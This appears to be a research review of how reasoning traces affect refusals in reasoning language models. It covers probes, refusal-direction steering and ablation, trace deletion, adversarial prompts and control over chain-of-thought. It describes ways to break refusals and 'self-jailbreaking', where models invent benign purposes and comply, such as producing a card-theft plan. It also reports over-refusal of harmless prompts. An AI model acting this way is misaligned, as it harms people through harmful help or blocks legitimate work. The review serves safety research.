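*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) argues that much less happens in the reasoning trace than its text suggests. The researchers studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 of them jailbreak-style and 500 about national security and public safety, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. For some analyses, they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750.

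Four classifiers read each final answer, without the trace, and voted on whether it was a refusal. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers voted that way, and a tie counted as compliance.

The researchers trained a probe to predict this verdict from the model's activation at the first token of its trace. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked refusals above compliances (0.5 is chance), was between 0.84 and 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was 76% to 88%. A second probe given only the token itself did little better than chance, so the information was in the activation. The signal stayed weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

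This need not contradict the finding that the trace can determine the outcome, because the probe predicts which prompts the model will refuse, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how outcomes vary between traces for the same prompt.

The probe provides very little evidence about the second question. An activation at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If two traces for the same prompt both begin with "Okay", the probe makes the same prediction for both, even if one ends in a refusal and the other in a harmful answer. This is common in distilled models. Yang and colleagues found that the vast majority of responses from two DeepSeek models began with "Okay", "Alright" or a similar word, even when the model later refused.

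The probe can still score well because many prompts have a predictable outcome. Suppose the outcome is fixed for 90 prompts out of 100 and depends on the trace for the other 10. A probe that gets the 90 right and guesses on the rest will be right about 95% of the time, without any information about what decides the other 10.

### How much of the trace is needed

Ri and colleagues also tested how soon the outcome becomes stable. They sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, as well as leaving it whole. From each cut, the model wrote eight final answers. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance at that cut is the average over traces of

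4*q*(1 − *q*)

An even split (*q* = 0.5) gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. Unanimous answers give 0. A 95–5 split gives 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19.

In all four models, the variance was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace, and it fell further with longer cuts. On average, the answers were about as consistent as a 95/5 split, which has a variance of 0.19. A minority of cases could still have been undecided, since the average would also be 0.19 if 81% of the cuts gave unanimous answers and 19% gave even splits.

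The experiment by Ri and colleagues supports a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. When they cut a trace, the model had to answer immediately, without the remaining reasoning. Suppose a model refuses all eight times when cut at 20% and complies all eight times after the whole trace. The continuation variance is 0 at both points, even though the later reasoning reversed the outcome.

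Such reversals are probably uncommon, because in the same study 70% to 97% of prompts kept their usual outcome whether reasoning was on or off. But Yamaguchi and colleagues' method is a better test of whether later reasoning can change the outcome, because the model writes the rest of the trace before answering. On prompts chosen because the trace affected the outcome, GPT-OSS-20B settled gradually on whether to refuse. This is compatible with the average that Ri and colleagues report for the same model, because their average covers all their prompts, including many on which the outcome was never in doubt.

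### When the text changes its mind

Traces often contain passages that look like deliberation. For example, sentences that lean towards helping may be followed by a concern and then by sentences that lean towards refusing. To find out whether such turns matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three language models from different companies labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral.

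Only 15% to 34% of the traces contained a switch between refusing and complying. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, sampled 100 final answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates. If the rate is 40% before a switch towards refusal and 90% after it, the switch has moved the outcome 50 percentage points in the direction the text suggests.

Between 71% and 92% of the changes in the text had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already fell on one side, and these hardly changed the outcome.

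These figures probably overstate how many of the changes have no effect. With 100 answers on each side, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would not normally count as statistically significant. A turn towards refusal also can't raise the refusal rate much when it is already near 100%. The labels are imperfect too. All three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of the passages, and a passage wrongly labelled as a change would be expected to have no effect.

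Some changes of stance affected the answer, and 87% to 98% of these pushed it in the direction the text implied. They were rare, averaging between 0.09 and 0.19 per trace. GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often, but about 28% of its changes affected the answer, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. This fits the more gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B.

### A trace can decide the outcome with little deliberation

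Together, the two studies suggest that a trace can determine whether a model refuses even though the model weighs few reasons in it. When a prompt could lead to either refusal or compliance, the model picks one of several likely openings, partly at random. Each later token continues the text so far, so an opening that leans towards refusal or compliance makes more text of the same kind likely. The answer depends on the trace because a different opening would have led to a different answer, but the model need not compare any reasons to reach it.

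Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found more evidence of one-way reasoning. They gave four reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the harmfulness of each trace and answer. Most traces stayed safe throughout. When a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to as well, so the models seldom recovered. They describe much of this safety reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made.

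In mathematics, by contrast, von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models nearly always recovered from errors planted in their traces. A wrong step in a calculation soon produces a contradiction or an implausible number. Text that starts to help with a harmful request contains no such contradiction, and each step can follow sensibly from the last. That may be why skill at catching mistakes carries over so poorly to harmful requests. However, Kim and Kumar used only harmful prompts, and a model that recognises a harmful request immediately need not explore it before refusing. Traces for ambiguous requests would test their description better.

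This makes the later part of a trace a less promising target for an attacker than it looks. If most self-critique there doesn't change the answer, removing it won't either. The opening has more influence in distilled models, but changing it can alter the outcome just by leading the model to continue differently, without suppressing any self-critique. Suppression has more chance of working on GPT-OSS-20B, because its later reasoning still affects the decision on some prompts.

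### What an early signal leaves open

Reasoning may still affect a model's decision even when a probe can predict that decision before the reasoning starts. An experiment on ordinary questions shows why. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five chat models to reason step by step about yes-or-no questions. One task was to judge whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. On this task, a probe applied just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with scores of 0.988 to 1.000.

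The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. In every model, more than half of the answers on this task flipped. When they only removed the reasoning, answers rarely changed on this task or most of the others. The models didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answer, but reasoning that implied a different answer could still change it. Refusals may work the same way. The early signal would then show what the model will do if nothing intervenes, and a different trace could still change the result.

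Similarly, within a single pass through a model's layers, information about harm can be present early and later computation can still affect whether the response is safe. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that vary how much computation they spend on each token, and found that a probe at layer 16 recognised harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. In two worked cases, changing how one later layer ran switched the response between safe and unsafe, although the probe had already marked the prompt as harmful.

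Recognising harm and committing to a refusal can also happen at different times. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a medical model's internal states into words as it handled 20 unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 and complied with 6. In these descriptions, safety concerns appeared in both groups. Refusal language appeared while the model was reading the request in only 5 of the 14 refused cases, but during the response it appeared in all 14 and in none of the other 6. With so few cases the timing is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that every early signal of refusal is already a decision. A probe may be partly detecting how dangerous the request looks.

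How much later reasoning contributes probably depends on how difficult the case is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions. On easier questions that mostly required recall, a probe could often detect the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on. The models backtracked or had sudden realisations almost only in responses where their internal confidence shifted substantially. If refusals follow the same pattern, later reasoning would matter more for borderline requests than for openly malicious ones.

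None of these larger-model results concerns refusals. The main experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues and Ri and colleagues covered open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and neither group tested the most capable commercial systems. Ri and colleagues also checked one 32-billion-parameter model and found the same strong separation between refusals and compliances at the first token, but this is little evidence of whether its later reasoning could change the outcome. Scale could make the trace matter less or more. Boppana and colleagues found that on the easier questions, the answer became readable earlier as models grew, which would give the trace less influence on the outcome. But larger models may also be better at using a trace to work through an unclear request.

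## What happens to refusals when reasoning is removed or steered

A reasoning trace can determine whether a model refuses, but this doesn't show what the model would have done without one. When researchers deleted the traces of several open models, most of the models refused more harmful requests than they did with a trace. If refusals depended on reflection in the trace, deleting it should have made the models comply more often. The main contrary result comes from *Beyond a Single Direction*, which deleted the trace and also steered the model against refusal.

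### Steering against refusal with different traces

The experiment tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based DeepSeek model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. The researchers computed a refusal direction from other prompts, used it to steer the model away from refusing, and varied the reasoning trace before the final answer.

One version kept the original trace, written before any steering, another had no trace, and in a third the model wrote a new trace while being steered. The researchers also gave this new trace to the model without steering. The table shows the share of the 100 requests that the model complied with.

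| Trace before the answer | No steering | Steering against refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| None | not tested | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | 48% | 94% |

(A direction computed at the end of the trace, instead of the end of the prompt, gave 43% with the original trace.)

Deleting the original trace raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%, and the paper concludes that the trace reinforces refusal. The rewritten trace produced 48% compliance without steering, so the text alone can produce much of the effect. Combining the rewritten trace with steering raised compliance to 94%. Steering alone and the rewritten trace alone can account for at most 87% of requests, even if they worked on entirely different ones, so for at least 7% of requests the model complied only when both were used.

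The experiment's design limits how strongly the rise from 39% to 70% supports the claim that refusals depend on reasoning.

### What the design leaves open

The steering weakened an internal signal for refusing, not the model's reflection, and the original reasoning trace partly made up for the loss. A written trace can therefore protect a refusal against an attack on the activations. Deleting the trace doesn't isolate the effect of no longer checking for harm, because it also removes everything else in the trace, such as the restatement of the request and any planning of an answer.

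The choice of requests matters even more, because the model had refused all 100 and compliance could only rise. A model that has just refused has usually written a trace that leans towards refusal, so deleting it removes support for refusing. Deleting the trace could instead produce a refusal when the model would otherwise answer, since that trace probably leans towards answering.

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests when it writes a trace and 95 when it doesn't. Deleting the trace makes this model much safer. But a researcher who tests only the 50 requests that it refused with a trace will miss the 45 or more new refusals and can see only the few requests that the model stops refusing.

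The experiment also has no run that removes the trace without steering, in either the main table or the appendix, so we can't tell how much of the 70% is due to steering and how much to the missing trace. Steering would account for all 70 points if the unsteered model had complied with none of the requests without its trace, but for only 30 if it had complied with 40% of them.

The original trace is also an artificial starting point, because the model wrote it before the steering began. In practice, someone steering a model would normally leave the steering on while the model wrote its trace, as in the condition that gave 94% compliance. Deleting the trace lowers compliance from 94% to 70%. The researchers suggest suppressing the trace as a defence when the activations contain a refusal signal.

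The measurements are less exact than they look in the table. The classifier that counted refusals agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test responses and mistook 16% of the refusals among them for compliance. One answer that the appendix presents as compliance lists methods only in general terms, then recommends learning about defence instead. The figures for the original trace are also the highest from a range of steering settings. These problems are too small to explain the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94%, but the gap between 39% and 43% means little.

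The experiment's closest link to reflection is the content of the traces. In the examples the researchers read, the original traces contained extended ethical reasoning, which the rewritten traces left out. The researchers did not check whether this was true of all the traces, or whether deleting only the ethical passages would have made the model comply more. The rewritten traces also included a plan for answering, so the 48% could come from the added planning, the missing ethical reasoning or both.

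In some of the original reasoning traces, the model worked through the harmful request in detail before refusing. In one example, only the final refusal had kept this material from the user, and the steered model turned the trace into an answer.

### Deleting the trace without steering

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a close substitute for the missing run. It tested the same 8-billion-parameter model, along with five other distilled DeepSeek models, without steering. The tests used 310 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set and 250 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, from the WildJailbreak test set. A classifier judged whether each response was safe.

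The researchers compared the models' normal traces with three alternatives: an empty trace, a brief fixed trace with no check for harm, and a longer trace produced by repeatedly preventing the model from ending its reasoning. The table shows the share of safe responses for the 8-billion-parameter model and the largest distilled model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Trace | 8B, plain requests | 8B, adversarial | 70B, plain requests | 70B, adversarial |
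|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.6% | 48.8% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Empty | 99.7% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Brief and fixed | 98.1% | 70.8% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Lengthened | 61.3% | 52.0% | 86.9% | 73.6% |

With an empty trace, at least 89% of each of the six models' responses were safe. The unsteered 8-billion-parameter model would therefore probably have refused nearly all of the 100 requests in the steering experiment even without a trace, although the two groups used different requests and scoring methods. If so, steering accounts for nearly all of the 70%, and deleting the trace alone would have had little effect.

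Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. They also scored the two separately for all of DeepSeek's R1 models, including the full-sized one. On the plain requests, 41.1% of responses were safe in both parts, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. So 63.5% of the answers were safe, still far below the 95% or more that the models reached with empty traces. The comparison included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many of those the models would refuse without a trace.

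The brief fixed trace gives the clearest evidence about reflection. On adversarial prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 96.8% safe responses after the empty trace but only 70.8% after the brief one. Neither trace contained any evaluation of harm, so a lack of reflection can't explain the difference. The brief trace was worded as if an answer would follow, and the model probably just continued accordingly, much as distilled models do after different opening sentences.

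The rewritten traces in the steering experiment may have worked the same way. If a model refuses almost everything after an empty trace but complies with 48% of requests after a trace that plans an answer, the planning explains its compliance better than the missing ethical reflection does.

### When more reasoning helps

Lengthening the traces made responses safer in all six models, which is evidence in favour of reflection. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to plain requests rose from 55.3% to 86.9%. The gains on adversarial prompts were mostly smaller. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model room to revise reasoning that was heading towards an unsafe answer.

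Ri and colleagues found almost no change when they forced four other models to reason past their natural stopping point. Jiang and colleagues could add a cue to look again each time the model tried to stop, while Ri and colleagues only prevented it from stopping. This difference in method might matter, as might the difference in models. The safety classifier may also have missed harmful passages in traces of up to 10,000 tokens, which would make the lengthened traces look safer than they were.

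If longer reasoning does help, safety first falls and then rises as the trace gets longer. The distilled models were safest with no trace, least safe with a normal one and in between with a very long one. A normal trace may be long enough for the model to start working on the request but too short for it to reconsider. An attacker who cut such a trace short would get less compliance, but one who prevented only the late reconsideration might get more. None of these experiments tested preventing only the reconsideration.

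### Cutting the trace short

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, gradually shortened the reasoning traces of two distilled DeepSeek models and forced the models to answer from what remained. The models refused more often as their traces got shorter. In the full traces, an internal signal of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped just before the answer. Shortening the traces made this drop smaller. Models with better safety training had little or no drop.

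This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on adversarial prompts and found that distilled models are safer with reasoning off. The agreement is weaker evidence because all three groups tested models from the same family, and all three included the Llama-based one with 8 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for these models. Their behaviour is good evidence that deleting a trace can increase refusals, but it may not be typical of reasoning models whose developers put more work into safety.

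### Reasoning on and off in four other models

Ri and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the same four models as in their probe experiment. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and labelled the prompt in each condition by whether more than half of the responses were refusals. Most prompts had the same label in both conditions.

In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, reasoning mostly turned refusals into compliance, which improved responses to harmless prompts but worsened responses to harmful ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning mostly turned compliance into refusal, which had the opposite effect. No model improved on both kinds of prompt. If reasoning had helped a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model should have refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones.

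A majority label can hide a large change in the refusal rate. If a model refused a prompt 31 times out of 32 without reasoning and 17 times with it, the label would stay the same. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted every shift in the refusal rate and calculated the average shift. Overall, these measures led to the same conclusion, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

They also cut the reasoning traces at intermediate lengths. In most of the models, compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts rose as more of the trace remained, while GPT-OSS-20B again showed the opposite trend. These results make it less likely that the difference between reasoning on and off is only an artefact of the empty trace, which is an unfamiliar format for a reasoning model.

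Most of the harmful prompts were adversarial, because the models rarely complied with plainer ones. With reasoning on, compliance with AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, ranged from 3.4% for Olmo-3-7B-Think to 11.9% for Qwen3-8B. Rates this low leave little room for reasoning to reduce compliance further. The comparison therefore mostly covers requests whose harm takes some effort to recognise, where one would expect reflection to help most.

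Removing the reasoning would, on balance, increase refusals in three of the four models. It could work as a jailbreak only on GPT-OSS-20B, and even there it would change the usual outcome for a minority of prompts.

### Does safety training of the trace explain the difference?

GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the four models clearly documented as trained by its developer to reason about a safety policy in its trace. Phi-4-Reasoning learned to reason from examples, without reinforcement learning, much as the distilled Qwen3-8B did. A natural explanation is that a model trained to consult a policy in its trace generates reasons to refuse there, while a model trained mainly to solve problems handles a harmful request like any other problem.

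DeepSeek's models offer some support. The company trained the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 with a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts before distilling it into the smaller models. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with normal traces, R1 gave safe responses to 84.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 19.2% to 55.3% for the distilled models. Training the smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning evidently didn't make them as safe.

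On adversarial prompts, however, the full-sized model gave only 62.8% safe responses, slightly fewer than the distilled model with 70 billion parameters. Safety training of the trace may have taught the model to react to requests that look harmful. If it had learned to recognize disguised harmful requests, it should have kept its advantage on these prompts.

The explanation is also based on very few models. GPT-OSS-20B is the largest of Ri and colleagues' four models and comes from a different developer, so its size or some other part of its training could be responsible. A better test would train two copies of one model to reason, include safety examples in only one copy's training traces, and compare how each behaves with reasoning on and off.

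Even if the explanation is right, such training may not teach good judgement. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful prompts, the lowest rate of the four models, but it also refused 44.9% of the harmless ones, the highest rate. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. Training a model to check a policy in its trace may mainly make it more likely to refuse. Removing the trace would then remove justified and unjustified caution alike.

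### Removing a refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues let their models reason but removed a refusal direction from the activations, rather than deleting the trace. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing such a direction reliably disabled refusals in the chat models they tested and barely affected other abilities.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two directions for each of their four reasoning models, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations averaged over the whole trace. They tested the effect on other prompts that all four models normally refused. Compliance rose in every model, but less reliably than in chat models. The models also lost some general ability, with scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically falling by 5% to 30% of their original values.

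The loss suggests that refusal and reasoning share more internal mechanisms in these models than in chat models. Hu and colleagues found a similar overlap between the direction for reflection and general reasoning. If removing a refusal direction also disrupts reasoning, that could explain some of the rise in compliance.

The true rise may also have been larger than measured, because Yamaguchi and colleagues gave responses that never finished a score of 0, the same as a refusal. This avoids counting unfinished text as harmful help, but it could make a model whose reasoning had become erratic look safer than it was.

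As in the steering experiment, the models had refused every test prompt before the intervention, so the result shows that the intervention can break refusals but not how it would change behaviour across all harmful requests. *Beyond a Single Direction* reported 94% compliance, which seems to conflict with the less reliable results here, but the two experiments used different methods. That paper subtracted a direction from one model, at settings chosen for their effect, while Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction entirely from four models.

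In one example, GPT-OSS-20B classified a request as forbidden under its policy in its normal trace and refused. After the intervention, the trace still contained legal concerns and described part of the request as suspicious, but the model then assumed a legitimate purpose and complied. The intervention seems to have weakened the evaluation of harm in this case without removing it. A single example can't show how common this is, but it shows why a rise in compliance is poor evidence that reflection has stopped.

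### Do adversarial prompts suppress evaluation or bypass it?

Most attackers can't edit a model's reasoning trace or activations, so they rely on prompts. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial prompt on six undefended reasoning models and measured success rates between 26% and 89%. Jiang and colleagues found that QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, gave safe responses 97.1% of the time to plain harmful requests but only 64.0% of the time to adversarial ones.

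These attack success rates don't show how the prompts worked, because three different mechanisms could produce the same rate. A prompt could make a model skip evaluating harm, which would be the suppression that the claim describes. It could also lead the model to evaluate the request and wrongly conclude that it is harmless, or to recognise the harm and comply anyway. In the last two cases, the model reflected on the request, but this didn't stop it from complying.

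The available descriptions fit the second and third possibilities better than the first. *Beyond a Single Direction* cites an attack after which models behaved as if they had already passed a safety check. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evaluations in which safety concerns appeared in the trace but often didn't stop the model under attack. *Beyond a Single Direction* also cites an attack that weakened the internal refusal signal, which is closer to suppression. But models represent harm and refusal separately, so a model with a weakened refusal signal could still recognise harm.

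To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to label the traces as well as the answers and count how often a successful attack left no evaluation of harm in the trace. This method would be imperfect because a model can evaluate a request in its activations without writing the evaluation down. Distilled models' high refusal rates after an empty trace show that they do something like this, and an attack that removed only the written check would leave the unwritten evaluation in place.

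### Telling a model what to leave out of its trace

The simplest way to suppress a model's reflection would be to tell it not to reflect. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes tests of how well models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge and programming. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction telling the model how to reason, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain keywords.

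Across 13 reasoning models, the share of traces that followed instructions about how to reason ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The models followed instructions about their final answers much more often. They also often wrote in the trace that they were breaking an instruction about their reasoning and kept breaking it, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

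Control was somewhat better in larger models but fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. Automatically optimised prompts improved control on the kinds of instruction they were tuned for, but the improvement transferred poorly to new kinds.

This suggests that directly asking a model to stop reflecting is an unreliable attack, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's tests contained no harmful requests and measured control over wording and style, not over the content of a safety check. Skipping a check might be easier than avoiding a word, because the model might only need to change course once instead of succeeding at every token. A model could also obey an instruction never to mention harm and still refuse. And an adversarial prompt can change a model's trace without containing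 any instructions about it.

Newer results are less reassuring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the largest model in its main experiments, already followed about half of the instructions to control its reasoning trace. The paper also found that leaving something out of a trace is a different skill from adding to it or changing its style. Across 12 models, those that were better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out, with an average correlation of −0.29. OpenAI plans to report trace control in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppressing reflection requires leaving something out, so a score averaged across all the instructions could stay low even as models get better at the skill this attack relies on.

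## Models that recognise harm and comply anyway

Models under attack often write in their reasoning traces that a request is dangerous and then help with it. This suggests that refusals may fail because something overrides the model's evaluation of the harm after it is made, rather than because reflection is suppressed. If so, an attacker would gain little by suppressing the evaluation, because it wasn't preventing the harmful answer.

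### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Yin and colleagues looked for the override inside the model. They trained a probe to predict from the activation at a single token whether the model would refuse:

*P*(refusal) = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *W* is the probe's list of weights and *b* is a constant. *W* · *h* is a weighted sum, as in the simple probe described earlier. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the total into a probability, which the researchers call the refusal score. A total of 3 gives a score of 0.95, 0 gives 0.5 and −2 gives 0.12.

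The probe was trained on activations from the model's last layer at the last token before the answer. That token comes after the prompt, the whole trace and the fixed tokens that close the trace. The refusals were responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, and the non-refusals were answers to harmless requests from UltraChat, a general chat dataset. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly and also worked on harmful requests from a different test set.

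The researchers then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace and found the late drop described earlier. In models with weak safety training, the score levelled off at about the same height as in related models with better safety training, then fell at the closing tokens, most sharply in deeper layers. In some of the better-trained models, it rose at those tokens. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models with weak safety training recognise the harm and, until the last few tokens, intend to refuse.

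### What the probe measures in the middle of a trace

In the probe's training data, the model had refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect either dangerous topics or refusals.

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, the first for how dangerous the topic is and the second for how close the model is to refusing. Refused harmful requests give (1, 1) and answered harmless ones give (0, 0). A probe that adds the two numbers scores the two kinds of request 2 and 0, which separates them perfectly. But a harmful request that the model is about to answer gives (1, 0) and scores 1, halfway to a refusal, even though its second number is 0. A high score in the middle of a trace may therefore mean only that the text is about something dangerous.

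The drop at the end is better supported. The topic doesn't change over the last few tokens, so the probe must be detecting something else there, and the researchers also trained it at this position. The closing tokens alone can't explain the drop, because better-trained models write similar tokens without it. Earlier in the trace, the probe is applied to kinds of token that weren't in its training data, so we can't infer from its 95% accuracy how well it works there.

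Other work also suggests that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS encodes the two in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), an attack made models comply even though their internal representation of harm remained strong. However, the probe used to measure that representation did not generalise as a harm detector across prompts from different sources.

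Yang and colleagues instead found the fall at the first token of the trace, in some of the same distilled DeepSeek models. They used directions taken from related chat models and averaged the signal over all layers. In the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, the signal also fell noticeably on harmless prompts, so part of the fall on harmful prompts may mark the start of a reasoning trace and have little to do with a loss of caution. Where a model appears to stop refusing depends on how researchers measure refusal.

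### The attention heads behind the drop

Yin and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that cause the drop. The tokens that close a trace are nearly the same every time, so information about a particular request has to reach them from earlier tokens, through the model's attention heads.

The researchers measured each head's contribution by applying the probe's weighted sum to that head's output alone at the point of the drop. Most heads had little effect, but a few, scattered across the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% on two test sets. Two unmodified DeepSeek models had rates between 19% and 38% on the same sets. The refusal score more than doubled when the researchers disabled 10% of the heads, but they didn't generate answers at this setting because removing many heads can make a model's output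 collapse.

The fall in the attack success rate is stronger evidence than the curve of refusal scores, because a separate classifier judged the model's actual answers. It shows that these heads contribute to harmful compliance, though how they do so is less clear. They may cancel a refusal that the model was about to give. They also attend to the trace, so they may instead pass on a decision to answer that the model had already reached in it. Either effect would lower the refusal score at the closing tokens.

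The researchers tested the model with the heads disabled on harmful prompts only, so disabling them may also make the model refuse more harmless ones. They warn that intervening on one behaviour can impair others, because the same activation carries information for several tasks. They also warn that models can partly compensate for a missing component.

### Reasoning that supplies an innocent purpose

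A model's reasoning trace sometimes shows how it gets from recognising harm to helping. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models that had learned to reason from harmless material, such as mathematics and programming problems. They used 313 harmful requests that contained no disguise or attempt at persuasion. The models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests before the training and 60% to 95% afterwards.

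The exact rates depend on the scoring. Yong and Bach had a language model rate each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and set the threshold for a successful attack at only 2. Yang and colleagues used a different classifier on the same set of requests and measured 37.4% for the Llama-based DeepSeek model, which is also one of Yong and Bach's nine models. But Yong and Bach scored the models the same way before and after training, and the increase is too large to come from a lenient threshold alone.

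In one of Yong and Bach's examples, a user asks for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model writes in its reasoning that this is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and produces the plan. Nothing in the request suggested this purpose. In other traces, the assumed purpose is fiction, research or simple curiosity. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. One of the models, s1.1, was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples, and they found none of the most common self-jailbreaking phrases in those examples.

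GPT-5 labelled the traces, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 250. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the trace had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The other 40% to 80% of successful attacks need another explanation, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved.

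They then examined the activations of the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They extracted one direction for compliance and another for how harmful a request appears to the model, using the chat model from which s1.1 was trained. Training on reasoning had shifted the model's activations at the end of a harmful request much further towards compliance.

To isolate the effect of self-jailbreaking sentences, the researchers paused the trace at each one, kept the earlier text the same, and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse. Across 102 cases, the original sentences lowered the harm score by an average of 2.9 and raised the compliance score by 3.1. The replacements changed them by only 0.1 and −0.2. The excuses therefore change the model's internal state, but this comparison did not measure whether replacing them also changed the final answer.

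In a steering experiment that measured the model's answers, the researchers raised the harm signal just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often. A stronger harm signal can therefore restore a refusal. This doesn't prove that the earlier fall in the signal caused the model to comply, because steering can also produce refusals unrelated to harm, as when Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests. An excuse in the trace doesn't always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with a small amount of safety material, about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse.

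The fall in the harm score complicates the idea that models recognise harm and comply anyway. By the time such a model answers, it may no longer represent the request as particularly harmful, so it may have revised its earlier judgement as well as overridden it. The revision comes from further reflection on the request and on who might have sent it, which weakens the refusal. Yong and Bach use this to explain why Jiang and colleagues found distilled models to be much safer with an empty trace, which leaves no room to justify complying.

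*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful steps in traces, distinguishes asking what the user intends from settling on a charitable answer in order to comply. A careful reader of an ambiguous request would ask the question without assuming the charitable answer. Suppressing all reflection would remove both behaviours, so it could make a model safer or less safe, depending on which was more common.

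### How often the judgement is overridden

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often unsafe answers follow a correct judgement of harm. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and split each reasoning trace into noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing how to respond. A language model judged whether the first stage identified the risk, and a safety classifier judged the final answer.

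In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had noticed the risk and then overridden its own judgement. In DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. The researchers sorted these overridden judgements into three kinds:

- In benign reframing, the model reinterprets a malicious purpose as an innocent one, such as education.
- In the warning type, it assumes that adding a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable.
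- In a logical fallacy, complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt lead it to a wrong conclusion.

| Model | Benign reframing | Warning | Logical fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
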